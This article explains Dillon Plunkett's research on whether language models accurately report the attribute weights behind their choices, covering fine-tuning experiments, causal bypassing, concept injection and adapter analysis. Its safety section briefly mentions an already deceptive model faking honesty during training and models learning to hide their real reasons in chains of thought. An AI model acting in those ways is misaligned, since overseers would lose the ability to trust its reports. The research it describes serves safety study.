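# Dillon Plunkett on whether language models can accurately introspect

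## Dillon Plunkett and what was known about models' self-reports by early 2025

Dillon Plunkett is a cognitive scientist who studies whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can accurately describe their own workings. When asked why it picked one option over another, a language model readily gives reasons. Those reasons may be a report, shaped by whatever drove the choice, or just a plausible story, and the two can read exactly alike. Models learn from vast amounts of human writing, including many people's explanations of why they prefer one flat or holiday to another, and a model could put together a convincing explanation from that material alone.

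In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) found that two OpenAI models could state with moderate accuracy how much weight they gave to different features of the options they chose between, and that training made these statements more accurate. The researchers did not conclude that the models introspect, since a model might reach the right answer in another way. In later work, Plunkett looks inside models to distinguish introspection from other ways of reaching the right answer.

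### Career and earlier research

Plunkett took a BA in philosophy and a PhD in cognitive neuroscience at Harvard. He did his PhD in the lab of Joshua Greene, a psychologist best known for his work on moral judgement. He was then a postdoc in the Subjectivity Lab of Jorge Morales, who had joined Northeastern University in 2021 with posts in psychology and philosophy (Zambrano 2021, *Meet our new COS Faculty*). After a research fellowship at the AI company Anthropic, Plunkett became Chief Scientist of Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit. According to *Dillon Plunkett*, his profile page at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he leads Eleos's empirical research on the sentience, moral status and potential well-being of AI systems.

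Plunkett's earlier research was about people, and some of it dealt with where beliefs come from. In *When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations* (2020), Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo ran five experiments on how a scientific explanation of why someone holds a belief affects people's confidence in it. In the first, participants read about a man who learns that a brain region was active when he affirmed, say, that there is a God. Participants thought he should become more confident if the story linked that region to true beliefs, and less confident if it linked the region to false ones. Across the later experiments, people tended to treat an explanation as support for the belief as long as the mechanism it described was working normally. Plunkett also published a 2023 paper with Greene and others, listed in dblp's *Dillon Plunkett*, on brain evidence for Spinoza's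 idea that people first accept whatever they understand and reject it only in a second step.

The debunking experiments start from a philosophical argument that applies almost unchanged to self-reports. If a person learns that some process would have led them to believe something whether or not it was true, they should no longer consider the belief supported. Likewise, if a model would have described itself the same way whatever was happening inside it, the description is poor evidence of what is happening there, even when it happens to be correct.

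### What people can tell about their own choices

Psychologists studied this problem in humans long before anyone studied it in machines. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often cannot accurately report what influenced their judgements and choices. They proposed that people who try to do so rely on general theories about what kinds of things cause what, rather than on a memory of the mental process.

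Their most famous evidence came from a mock consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

A less famous experiment gives better evidence of where the explanations come from. Students read a harrowing scene from a John Updike novel, some with and some without a passage describing a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who saw the passage only afterwards predicted nearly the same effects. If people who never had an experience describe its influence in the same way as people who did,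 the experience probably contributes little to the description.

Nisbett and Wilson did not hold that people are always wrong. When the real cause is conspicuous, and is also the kind of thing anyone would expect to be a cause, the everyday theory gives the right answer and the report comes out accurate without any inward look. This is the part of their argument that matters most for language models, which have absorbed more everyday theories than any person. The 1977 demonstrations do have a limit as evidence about accuracy in general, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately picked situations in which they expected people to go wrong. (They add that their own guesses about which influences would matter were no better than their subjects'.)

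Philosophers still disagree about the stockings study. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics wrongly take the causes of a decision process as the target of introspection, when the target should be the process itself. On that reading, a shopper who overlooks the effect of position may still know how she compared the stockings. The objection has some force, and it suggests that asking people about a part of the process would be a fairer test.

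One such part is an attribute weight, which is how much one feature of an option counts for or against it in a choice. Suppose someone choosing a home to rent gives size a weight of 0.75 and kitchen quality a weight of 0.20, and scores each home from 0 to 1 on both. A very large home with a poor kitchen (1.0 and 0.1) gets a total of 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.77. A medium-sized home with a superb kitchen (0.5 and 1.0) gets 0.575, so the person chooses the larger home. After many such choices, an observer can estimate the weights from the choices alone and compare them with the weights the person reports.

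Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) did this with people in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Each participant made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes, and only then learned that they would have to describe how they chose. The researchers fitted models of decision-making to the choices, allowing for common shortcuts such as deciding on a single feature, and correlated the fitted attribute weights with the ones participants reported. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear match, and 0 means no linear relation.) The average correlation was .80 in one study of rental homes, .86 in a second, and .57 in a study of films. Plunkett and colleagues later cited about .80 as the highest figure found in humans, although the second study's was higher.

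A sample of 147 decision scientists had expected much lower numbers. They predicted an average of .44 for the rental homes, and only three of them guessed as high as .80. Part of the accuracy was easy to achieve, since about half the participants in the homes studies relied on one attribute and only had to name it. Excluding those people lowered the averages to .75, .82 and .52, still well above what the experts expected.

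Accuracy alone would not have answered Nisbett and Wilson, so Morris and colleagues added a control. They showed a second group every choice an original participant had made and paid them according to how accurately they inferred that person's weights. These observers had the same outward evidence and common sense as the choosers, and they did fairly well, but the choosers' correlations were higher by an average of .17 for homes and .25 for films. Morris and colleagues read this as a first-person advantage that plausibly comes from introspection. They concede that choosers might instead draw on private background knowledge, such as memories of past decisions, though neither experience with renting or films nor demographic similarity between observer and chooser predicted accuracy.

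Morris and colleagues also proposed a stronger test, in which an experimenter would change how a person chooses, in a way nobody could guess beforehand, and see whether the person's account changed to match. The available tools for doing this to people are weak (they suggest subtle visual cues), but fine-tuning is a standard way to do it to language models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples, which adjusts the numbers inside the network until its answers resemble the examples. An experimenter can pick attribute weights at random and fine-tune a model on choices that follow them, giving it preferences that common sense does not predict.

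Memory is also easier to control in models than in people. A person can remember their choices and infer the weights from them, as an observer would. A model works from its context window, the text available to it while it produces an answer. If it makes the choices in one window and is asked about the weights in a fresh one, it cannot infer its preferences by rereading its choices. Adam Morris, who led the human study, is also a co-author of *Self-Interpretability*.

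### Two studies of models' self-knowledge

By early 2025, researchers had used fine-tuning to test what models can report about themselves, and Plunkett and colleagues built on two of these studies. The earlier one, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), defines a model as having introspective access to a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. This definition rules out some sources of the knowledge but does not specify how the model gets it.

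The researchers asked models to predict their own behaviour. In a typical question, they gave a model a list of animals and asked what the second character of its answer would be if it were asked to continue the list. They asked for a property of the answer because a model asked "what would you answer?" could have ignored the hypothetical and simply continued the list. They did not let the models write out their reasoning, and they checked each prediction by giving the same model only the list in a separate context.

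Without training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Fine-tuning on 30,000 examples of correct self-predictions raised the accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, from 32.6% to 49.4% on datasets that it had not trained on. The next experiment tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than another model trained to predict it. Llama 70B, a model from Meta, predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable of the two, reached only 31.8% after training on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for a Llama trained to predict it. Since each model predicted itself better than the other did, general ability cannot explain the gap. A shortage of data does not explain it either, because in a separate analysis GPT-4o's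 accuracy about Llama levelled off at 35.2%, with no meaningful gain after the first 10,000 examples.

Two further results are harder to explain by memorised facts. The training examples contained only each model's single most likely answer, yet the trained models gave sensible probabilities to their less likely answers. On the animal lists, the average error in predicting Llama's probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 when Llama was trained on itself, but only to 21.3 when a different model was trained to make the predictions. Binder and colleagues also took a GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of them self-predictions. The model's behaviour changed, and so did its self-predictions, which matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. A model repeating stored facts about its earlier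 behaviour should have kept predicting that behaviour.

The ability was narrow. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict something about a long response, such as the main character of a story they would write. GPT-4o was also slightly better than Llama itself at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when challenged with a question such as "Are you sure?" (76.5% to 74.5%).

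Binder and colleagues suggest a mechanism, which they call self-simulation, that would explain the trouble with long answers. A model given the words "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second character of the continuation may internally compute the continuation, "Fuji", and then read off the "u". It can compute a single word in one pass through the network, but probably not a whole story.

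*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) criticizes the comparison between models, pointing out that two models with different training data or built-in tendencies may differ in how well they predict each other for reasons unrelated to introspection. Training each model to predict the other partly answers this objection by showing that neither is simply the better predictor. It does not rule out that a model's own behavior is easier for it to learn than another model's.

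Plunkett and colleagues accept that the models had privileged access, a way of knowing about themselves that outside observers lack. But they object that self-simulation only lets a model predict its answers, which an experimenter can find out by running it. A model could predict all its choices between condos this way and still be unable to say whether floor area or ceiling height had decided them.

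The second study came closer to testing whether models can report the reasons for their behaviour. In *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025), Jan Betley, Xuchan Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of behaviour that shared a broad tendency, such as choosing the riskier option, and then asked the models about themselves. Plunkett and colleagues recount that models trained to choose riskier options described themselves as risk-seeking, although nothing in the context window indicated the tendency and the training data did not explicitly contain the description. Similarly, models trained to write code with security holes produced sentences such as "The code I write is insecure". Betley and colleagues call this behavioural self-awareness.

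The result rules out simple repetition, but Plunkett and colleagues see two possible explanations for it. The model may have some access to its own tendency when it answers. Or the training that made it choose risky options may, as a side effect, also have made it describe itself as risk-seeking, in which case the choices and the description have a common origin but the description does not depend on the choices. The model's answers do not show which explanation is correct. Researchers have nonetheless tended to favour the first. In 2026, for example, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog cited both studies as evidence that models have some privileged access to their learned behaviours, while warning that current models' self-reports are often unreliable.

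The tendencies in the second study were also very broad. "Risk-seeking" is a single label with an obvious opposite, so a model needs little information about itself to get it right, and the label doesn't show how the model made trade-offs in any particular decision. Plunkett and colleagues used the same method of training in a disposition without ever stating it and then asking about it, but they made the disposition a set of random attribute weights. To answer accurately, a model had to report whether ceiling height counted for or against a condo, and by how much.

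## The 2025 experiments: can a model state the weights behind its choices?

To test whether a model can report how it makes trade-offs, Plunkett and colleagues first had to give it trade-offs that nobody could guess. They used two 2024 OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They published the results in May 2025 and revised the paper that November.

### Giving the models random preferences

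The preferences belonged to 100 characters, among them Macbeth, Thor and Jason Bourne, and each character shopped for one kind of thing. Macbeth always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed on the same five measurable attributes. For Jason Bourne's central vacuum system, these were suction power, noise, dirt capacity, hose reach and filtration efficiency. (GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came up with the characters, products and attributes, and the researchers edited them lightly.)

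For each character, the researchers drew five random target weights between −100 and 100. A negative weight means the character likes an option less when it has more of that attribute. As with the rental homes earlier, the character chooses the option with the higher weighted total.

Here is an invented example, in which 0 stands for the lowest value an attribute can have and 1 for the highest:

| Attribute | Weight | Condo A | Points for A | Condo B | Points for B |
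|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 80 | 0.5 | 40 | 0.7 | 56 |
| Ceiling height | −40 | 0.9 | −36 | 0.3 | −12 |
| Natural light | 20 | 0.4 | 8 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Walkability | −60 | 0.2 | −12 | 0.5 | −30 |
| Quiet | 10 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **6** | | **25** |

This Macbeth chooses condo B. The condo's biggest advantage is its low ceilings, which put it 24 points ahead of A on ceiling height, although most buyers would consider them a drawback.

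The researchers fine-tuned each model on 50 choices per character, or 5,000 in all. Each example showed two options and the letter of the one the character preferred, but never the weights. Since the weights were random, a character was as likely to want a small condo with low ceilings as a large one with high ceilings.

Fine-tuning does not always work as intended, so the researchers also measured the weights each model had actually learned. They gave each model 50 new choices per character, each in its own context window, and used logistic regression to find the five weights that best predicted the choices from the differences between the options. Fifty varied choices narrow down the possible weights far more than a single choice would, since someone who cared only about floor area would also have picked condo B. The learned weights correlated with the target weights at .84 for GPT-4o and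 .87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models had learned most of what the researchers set out to teach them.

However, the regression describes only a model's choices, not the network that produced them. It would return five numbers even for a model that chose in a way completely unlike a weighted sum. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) accordingly groups this experiment with studies of whether models can describe "features of their own output distributions". Plunkett and colleagues go further and describe the weights as details of an internal process. The close match with the targets suggests that a weighted sum is at least a fair summary of how the models chose, but the experiment can't show how the network produced those choices.

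### What the models reported

The researchers collected the self-reports in a fresh context window. The prompt named the character and showed two options, but told the model not to reveal its decision and to state instead "how heavily you believe you weighted each of the five dimensions", on a scale from −100 to 100. The researchers wanted the model to face a choice without writing down its answer, because a written answer would have been a clue to the weights. They did this ten times per character and averaged the reports, excluding any in which the model omitted or invented an attribute.

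The researchers then correlated the reported weights with the learned ones. The two reports below, also invented, show what correlations of .50 and .75 can look like for the condo example:

| Attribute | Weight in use | Report with a correlation of .50 | Report with a correlation of .75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 80 | 50 | 60 |
| Ceiling height | −40 | 40 | 20 |
| Natural light | 20 | 70 | 50 |
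| Walkability | −60 | −20 | −50 |
| Quiet | 10 | −20 | −20 |

The .50 report correctly has floor area counting for a condo and walkability counting against it, but wrongly makes natural light the most important attribute. The .75 report correctly puts floor area at the top and walkability at the bottom. Both get the direction wrong for ceiling height and quiet. The study's own correlations each cover 500 weights, five for each of 100 characters. If weights and reports both followed bell curves centred on zero, a correlation of .5 would mean getting the direction right for about 67% of attributes, and .75 would mean about 77%, compared with 50% for guessing.

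The correlations were .54 for GPT-4o (95% interval .47 to .62) and .50 for GPT-4o-mini (.42 to .59). The intervals show the range of values that fit the data best. These figures are for averages of ten answers, and a single answer would probably be less accurate.

Random weights and separate context windows kept the models from guessing the weights or reading them off their own choices. Common sense could still have helped a little, because the models had not learned the target weights perfectly, and any remnants of their original preferences would be easier to guess. To check this, the researchers gave the same report prompts to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini without the preference training. Their reports correlated with the trained models' learned weights at only .10 (interval .02 to .19) and −.01 (−.09 to .08). Common sense may have helped GPT-4o slightly, but a correlation of .10 accounts for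 only about 1% of the variation in the learned weights, compared with 29% for a correlation of .54.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the evidence for introspection in language models is insufficient, yet they call this finding the "most carefully controlled positive result" of its kind. They add that the model has privileged access only relative to an observer who sees a single context window. Anyone who can collect enough of its choices can estimate the weights, which is how the experimenters measured them. The comparison with people is therefore incomplete. In the human study by Morris and colleagues, choosers described their own weights better than observers who had seen all their choices, whereas here an observer who ran a regression on the choices would do better than the model.

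The use of characters raises a different doubt, because a model that reports Macbeth's taste in condos may be describing Macbeth rather than itself. The researchers used characters to keep the 100 sets of preferences separate, and because AI companies often train models to deny having preferences of their own. They have since run similar experiments in which the model chose for itself, and they say the results were much the same, but they gave no figures.

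### Training on correct reports

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to make the reports more accurate. They took the models that had already learned the preferences and fine-tuned them again on the report prompts, with the correct weights as the answers. They call this introspection training because they prompt the model to introspect, and they take no position on whether it does. The researchers trained each model on one example for each of 50 characters and tested it on the other 50, then repeated this with the two halves swapped and averaged the results.

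The correlation rose to .74 for GPT-4o (interval .68 to .80) and .75 for GPT-4o-mini (.69 to .81), close to the highest figure Plunkett and his colleagues cite for people, about .80. The interval for the overall improvement was .16 to .29.

Because the researchers drew each character's weights independently, the correct answers for Macbeth contain no information about Thor's. If a model trained only on Macbeth's answers reports Thor's weights correctly, the information must come from the earlier training on Thor's choices. The researchers used the target weights as the correct answers, although the learned weights would have described the model more accurately. The gaps between the two probably came from common sense, and the researchers did not want the training to succeed by teaching the models to report those gaps.

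Fifty examples is very few compared with the 30,000 that Binder and colleagues used to train models to predict their own behaviour. Training on so few examples probably helped the models express information they already had, rather than giving them a new way of finding out about themselves.

Part of that improvement may have come from learning to use the scale. The model is asked how "heavily" it weighted each attribute, but the prompt does not explain what a negative number means. A model that understood this as a question about importance would answer 60 for walkability when the weight was −60. In the condo example, a report with all five sizes right but no minus signs would have a correlation of only .20 with the weights. A few dozen examples with many minus signs could correct that misunderstanding and greatly improve accuracy without teaching the model anything new about its preferences.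 Repeating the first experiment with a prompt that explains the minus sign would show how much of the improvement comes from this. Learning the scale would not be enough to explain the final correlations, because a model also needs information about the random weights to report them that accurately.

### Preferences the models already had

The third experiment tested native weights, the ones a model uses without any preference training, because these are what people will mostly want to know about in practice. The researchers used 100 new characters with new things to buy, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals, and estimated the weights from 100 choices per character. They asked for reports of these weights before and after introspection training, which this time covered all 100 original characters.

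The correlation between reported and native weights rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. The interval for the overall improvement was .21 to .35. Plunkett and colleagues conclude that the training improves models' ability to explain their behaviour more generally, not just their ability to report preferences that came from fine-tuning.

This is much weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the first experiment, because native weights are not random. The models had not been given Jean Valjean's breakfast preferences, so they presumably chose according to what people in general, or people like him, would want. They could have used the same common sense to report their weights. A model asked how much a typical shopper cares about sugar or price might describe its own choices quite well without any access to how it made them. Asking in a fresh context window does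 not prevent this, because the model has the same common sense there.

Plunkett has since proposed this explanation himself for other models. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the preference training on openly available Qwen3 models. Before this training, all but the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) already reported their weights better than chance, and the larger models were more accurate. The researchers suggest that the models' choices and reports reflect the same common sense.

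Common sense does not explain the improvement as easily. The correct answers in introspection training were random weights, many of which go against what most shoppers want, so the training should have discouraged answers based on common sense. But learning to use the scale could explain a good part of the improvement. Many ordinary preferences, such as those about price or noise, are negative, and a model that had reported them as large positive numbers would become more accurate once it learned to add a minus sign.

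This experiment had no counterpart to the observers in the human study. A simple version would compare GPT-4o's reports with GPT-4o-mini's native weights, and the other way round. If each model's reports matched the other's choices as well as its own, there would be no reason to think they contained more than shared common sense. If each model's reports matched its own choices clearly better, the third experiment would be much stronger evidence that training improves self-knowledge in general.

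### Why accurate self-reports would help with safety

Researchers usually study language models by observing how they respond to different inputs or by trying to work out what the parts of the network do, which is called mechanistic interpretability. Plunkett and colleagues propose a third approach, which is to ask the model, as people ask one another about their motives.

Their most modest suggestion is that interpretability researchers could treat self-reports as hypotheses. If a model reports giving a lot of weight to some factor, researchers can look for evidence of that inside the network, and their tests should show whether the report is wrong. Moderately accurate reports could already be useful in this way.

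A more ambitious use is to train models on self-reports that researchers can check, then rely on their reports where checking is impossible. Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed this kind of training in 2023. Attribute weights suit it because researchers can find the right answers by regression, but that also means they don't need a model to report them. The benefit therefore depends on whether the training carries over to things that are harder to measure. Plunkett and colleagues hope that models might learn to disclose dangerous motives, such as a drive to gain power, or to reveal that an answer rests on biased or invented information. Their experiments show only that training on one set of shopping decisions improves self-reports about another.

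They also see a use for the method in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Developers and safety researchers read this text for signs of trouble, but it does not always mention what influenced the answer. Many researchers consider it unsafe to train models directly on their chains of thought to make them more honest, because a model might learn to hide its real reasons. Plunkett and colleagues suggest training models on separate self-reports instead, and hope this would make their reasoning more faithful too. This is only a proposal, as neither of their models was a reasoning model. The need for such methods has grown since they wrote. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, based on its tests of unreleased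 models.

Other researchers have tried training models to describe their internals more directly. According to Singh and colleagues, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* fine-tuned models to describe their internal features and causal structure, and found that models explain their own internals better than other models can. Singh and colleagues doubt that this amounts to introspection. A model should have an advantage even without introspecting, because it already works with its own internal representations, whereas another model first has to learn to translate them.

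The researchers acknowledge several limits to their experiments. Choosing between consumer goods is artificial, and people need insight into a model's motives more in other settings. They did not test whether introspection training helps with anything besides such choices, and they suspect that it does not yet generalise very far. The training also would not help with a model that is already deceptive and understands its situation well enough to fake honesty while being trained. They hope that such training, together with other safety measures, would make deception less likely to develop.

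Plunkett and colleagues also did not establish how the models produced accurate reports. In the abstract of the first version, they wrote of developing models' capacity to "introspect and explain their own functioning", but in the revised abstract they wrote of explaining instead of introspecting. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better. They concede that the accurate reports may be a side effect of the training on choices, as they had said of the models trained to take risks.

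## From accurate report to introspection: causal bypassing and a test inside the model

Plunkett and colleagues concede that the accurate reports may have been a side effect of the training on choices. If so, the models may have been repeating a stored description. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices could have left something like "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" in the network, which a model could state without using the process that makes the choices. The researchers call this cached self-knowledge in a later summary of their 2025 paper. Asking about the weights in a fresh context window does not rule it out, because the description would be in the network, not in the text.

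A self-report is grounded if the speaker gives it because they are in the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A cached description can be accurate without being grounded, as can an explanation that a person gets right from everyday theory. Plunkett and his co-authors now use the word "introspection" in a sense that requires both accuracy and grounding.

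### Causal bypassing

On 28 November 2025, Adam Morris and Plunkett published a post arguing that cached self-knowledge is one case of a problem that affects most tests of introspection in language models. In a typical test, researchers change something inside a model and see whether its self-report changes to match. They hope that the change alters an internal state, which then alters the report. But the result would look the same if the change altered the state and separately altered the report by a route that didn't pass through the state. Morris and Plunkett call this causal bypassing. Earlier researchers had noticed the possibility in their own experiments, but nobody had named it or described it as a general problem.

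In the 2025 experiment, the change was fine-tuning and the state was how the model weighed attributes. If the chain is right, a model reports −40 for ceiling height because it weighs ceiling height at about −40. If the fork is right, fine-tuning produced the weighing and the report separately, and a model that lost the weighing would still report −40. Random weights and untrained control models do not distinguish the two explanations, since both begin with the same training.

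Morris and Plunkett care about the difference because it could matter in new situations. A cached fact can work well in the situations that training covered, but training cannot supply one for every situation. If a model behaves differently in an unfamiliar situation, it might keep repeating its old description, whereas a grounded report should change with the behaviour. Safety researchers also need self-reports most in unfamiliar situations.

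To rule out causal bypassing, an experimenter needs a change that alters an internal state and could not plausibly produce the right report except through that state. When they wrote the post, Morris and Plunkett knew of only one experiment that seemed to meet this standard.

### Lindsey's concept injection and Shiller's objection

That experiment comes from Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which first appeared in October 2025. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, recorded Claude's activations at the point where it was about to answer the request "Tell me about" followed by some word, and subtracted the average activations for other words. He used the difference as a pattern for that word's concept. He then told the model that he could inject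 thoughts into its network and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, he added a pattern to its activations while it answered.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then identified the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials with the most effective layer and strength of injection. Anthropic's publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no. The model did not say yes more often, so the injections were not simply making it agreeable.

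Morris and Plunkett put more trust in a model's "yes" than in its naming of the concept. Injecting the pattern for "ocean" makes a model more likely to write about oceans whether or not it detects the injection, so naming the concept could easily be causal bypassing. But a pattern such as the one for text in capital letters has nothing to do with being the subject of an experiment. Morris and Plunkett saw no way for that pattern to make a model report an injection unless the model had registered the change in its own activations.

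Derek Shiller, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, suggested in a comment on the post how a model could correctly report an injected thought without noticing it. Anthropic lists him as about to join Eleos, where Plunkett works. He imagines a playwright who can win $1,000 by working the word "aardvark" naturally into a play. In one scene, a scientist stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether he feels anything, so the playwright has the patient say yes, he sees an aardvark. The patient's "yes" is there because of the bet, and nobody has noticed an aardvark. An injected pattern might similarly give the model an impulse to mention the concept, and when the model is asked whether it detects an injected thought, saying yes is the easiest way to bring it up.

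The way Lindsey made the patterns adds to the worry. In *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, Shiller points out that activations taken just before a model talks about a word may contain an intention to talk about it as well as the concept itself. The unrelated questions don't rule this out, because saying yes to most of them would give the model no chance to mention the concept.

Lindsey therefore tried a new prompt, which told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it did not detect an injected thought. A model steered toward mentioning the ocean could now do so without claiming to detect anything. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. Shiller accepted this as decent evidence for Lindsey's interpretation but still thought something subtler than introspection might explain the answers. Morris and Plunkett added a note to their post conceding that causal bypassing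 might affect even the yes-or-no part of the experiment.

The discussion also led to an idea for a harder test: ask about one concept while injecting another, so that a model making up its answer would tend to say no. *Introspection or entropy?* describes a similar test, in which open models said yes about equally often whether or not the two concepts matched. Singh and colleagues suspect that such models are responding to anything unusual rather than to the injection.

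### Repeating the 2025 experiment on open models

Even if concept injection shows introspection, it concerns thoughts an experimenter planted, not how a model makes decisions. To find out whether reports of attribute weights are grounded, Atkinson and colleagues needed models whose insides they could examine, which ruled out GPT-4o. They used five Qwen3 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. They froze each model and trained only an adapter, a small set of additional numbers attached to its layers, so everything the model learned about the characters' preferences was in the adapter. As in the first 2025 experiment, they trained only on choices, never on reports.

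Models of every size learned to choose well, with a correlation of about .9 between target and learned weights. Faithfulness, the correlation between learned and reported weights, fell as the random preferences replaced the models' common-sense ones, and began to recover only in the 32-billion-parameter model. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with clearly negative scores. A model with no information about its preferences should score about zero, so these models apparently had some information but reported it backwards. The researchers have no firm explanation for this.

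After adjusting how they trained the largest model, they saved copies of it during training. At checkpoint 1000, its choices already correlated at .82 with the target weights, but its faithfulness was only about .25. By checkpoint 3000, the correlation had risen to .92 and faithfulness to .83. That faithfulness score is higher than either OpenAI model reached even after introspection training, although the two studies measured the weights slightly differently. Learning to make the choices was evidently not enough to produce accurate reports, and whatever else was needed came later in training.

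The delay may be specific to the Qwen model. When the researchers repeated the training on Google's Gemma-4, accurate reports again appeared only in the larger of two sizes (31 billion parameters), but they developed either alongside the choices or not at all. The delay also disappeared when the researchers let the Qwen model reason in writing before answering, with fairly accurate reports even at the early checkpoints. The model may have worked out its preferences by considering imaginary choices in writing, which would be inference from its own behaviour rather than introspection.

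### Where the adapter holds the preferences

The two checkpoints made similar choices, but only one reported on itself accurately. To compare them, the researchers removed the adapter from one layer after another, starting from either end of the 64-layer network, and measured how well the choices and reports still followed the target weights. The removals affected the later checkpoint 5 to 6 layers earlier in the network than the other one. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the model already has mechanisms for putting its internal information into words, and that these mechanisms can use the preferences only if those are available early enough in the network.

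They tested this idea by controlling which layers could learn the preferences. The Qwen model with 14 billion parameters has 40 layers, and it could not report its preferences accurately when the adapter covered all of them. When the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, it reported them much more accurately and still chose well. The adapter's smaller size does not explain the improvement, because faithfulness was around zero or negative when they froze the early layers and trained only later ones. The experiment is good evidence that the location of the preferences matters, because the researchers set it themselves. It does not explain why training moved the preferences to earlier layers in the largest model.

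It may also help explain the negative scores. The researchers speculate that the 14-billion-parameter model forms a usable representation of the preferences in its early layers and a misleading one in its later layers, and that the smaller models form only the misleading one.

### Comparing choices and reports

If accurate reports draw on the same preferences as the choices, the same parts of the adapter should matter for both. To test this, the researchers trained pairs of new, much smaller adapters. Each pair learned the same new character from the same examples, but one adapter was trained on top of checkpoint 1000 and the other on top of checkpoint 3000. The researchers kept 32 pairs in which both adapters led to good choices but only the one on checkpoint 3000 led to accurate reports.

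They then used attribution patching, which estimates how much each part of a network contributes to an answer. In this version, they gradually turned an adapter up from off to fully on and calculated how much of the resulting change in the answer came from each part. They did this once for choices and once for reports, then compared the two sets of scores. A similarity of 1 means the same parts matter in the same proportions, and 0 means there is no relation.

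The average similarity was .34 for the accurate self-reporters and .08 for the inaccurate ones, a difference of .26 (95% interval .16 to .36). In the accurate models, choices and reports both relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate models, reports relied most on layer 38, but choices relied most on layer 49.

Attribution scores are only estimates, so the researchers checked them by switching off parts of the adapters. They ranked an adapter's matrices, the blocks of numbers that make it up, by importance for one task, then left only the top few on and tested the model on the other task. The models that reported accurately on themselves needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover a given share of the adapter's full effect.

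This method doesn't require anyone to read the reports, so it could in principle work on reports in a code or an unknown language. For now it can distinguish groups of models but not individual ones, because scores varied a lot among the accurate self-reporters, and some were as low as those of the inaccurate ones. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which reports its preferences correctly but by an ungrounded route. They also caution that they studied adapters rather than whole models, and that the preferences were simple weighted sums of five attributes.

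The comparison also confounds accuracy with training length, because every accurate self-reporter was built on the later checkpoint and every inaccurate one on the earlier. Longer training might make choices and reports rely on the same parts of the model for reasons unrelated to accuracy. An additional analysis avoids this problem by comparing 100 characters within checkpoint 1000, which described some characters much more accurately than others. Similarity tended to be higher for the characters it described more accurately, but the correlation was only .197 (interval .006 to .375), which accounts for about 4% of the variation. The researchers call this "a sign of life rather than a standalone finding".

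### One set of preferences with two uses

If the reports came from a wholly separate cached description, different parts of the adapter would probably produce the choices and the reports. In the accurate models these parts overlap, which is evidence against a wholly separate description but does not show that a model observes its decisions as it makes them.

Suppose a cook follows a recipe card and, when asked how much salt is in the soup, reads the amount off the card. Changing the card would change both the soup and her answer. But she did not watch the salt going in, so if her hand slipped, her answer will be wrong. A model might similarly use a single set of preferences for Macbeth both to choose condos for him and to answer questions about his taste.

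Shiller proposes this kind of explanation for the earlier fine-tuning studies. A model can use what it knows about Spider-Man to predict both what he would do and how he would describe himself, without examining itself. He finds the 2025 study particularly interesting because, if he is right, a model's picture of a character must include precise trade-offs between attributes.

Whether this would count as introspection depends on what the report is about. Atkinson and colleagues treat a shared cause as evidence of grounding, and a report about the model's preferences would be grounded if the model derived it from those preferences. But the model was asked how heavily it weighted each attribute "while making your decision", so a grounded answer has to depend on the weighing itself.

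If later training changed the model's preferences, reports that drew on those preferences should change too, whereas a separate cached description might not. But if something else swayed a particular decision, such as a flattering phrase in a condo listing, the report would leave that out. People often most want explanations for decisions like these.

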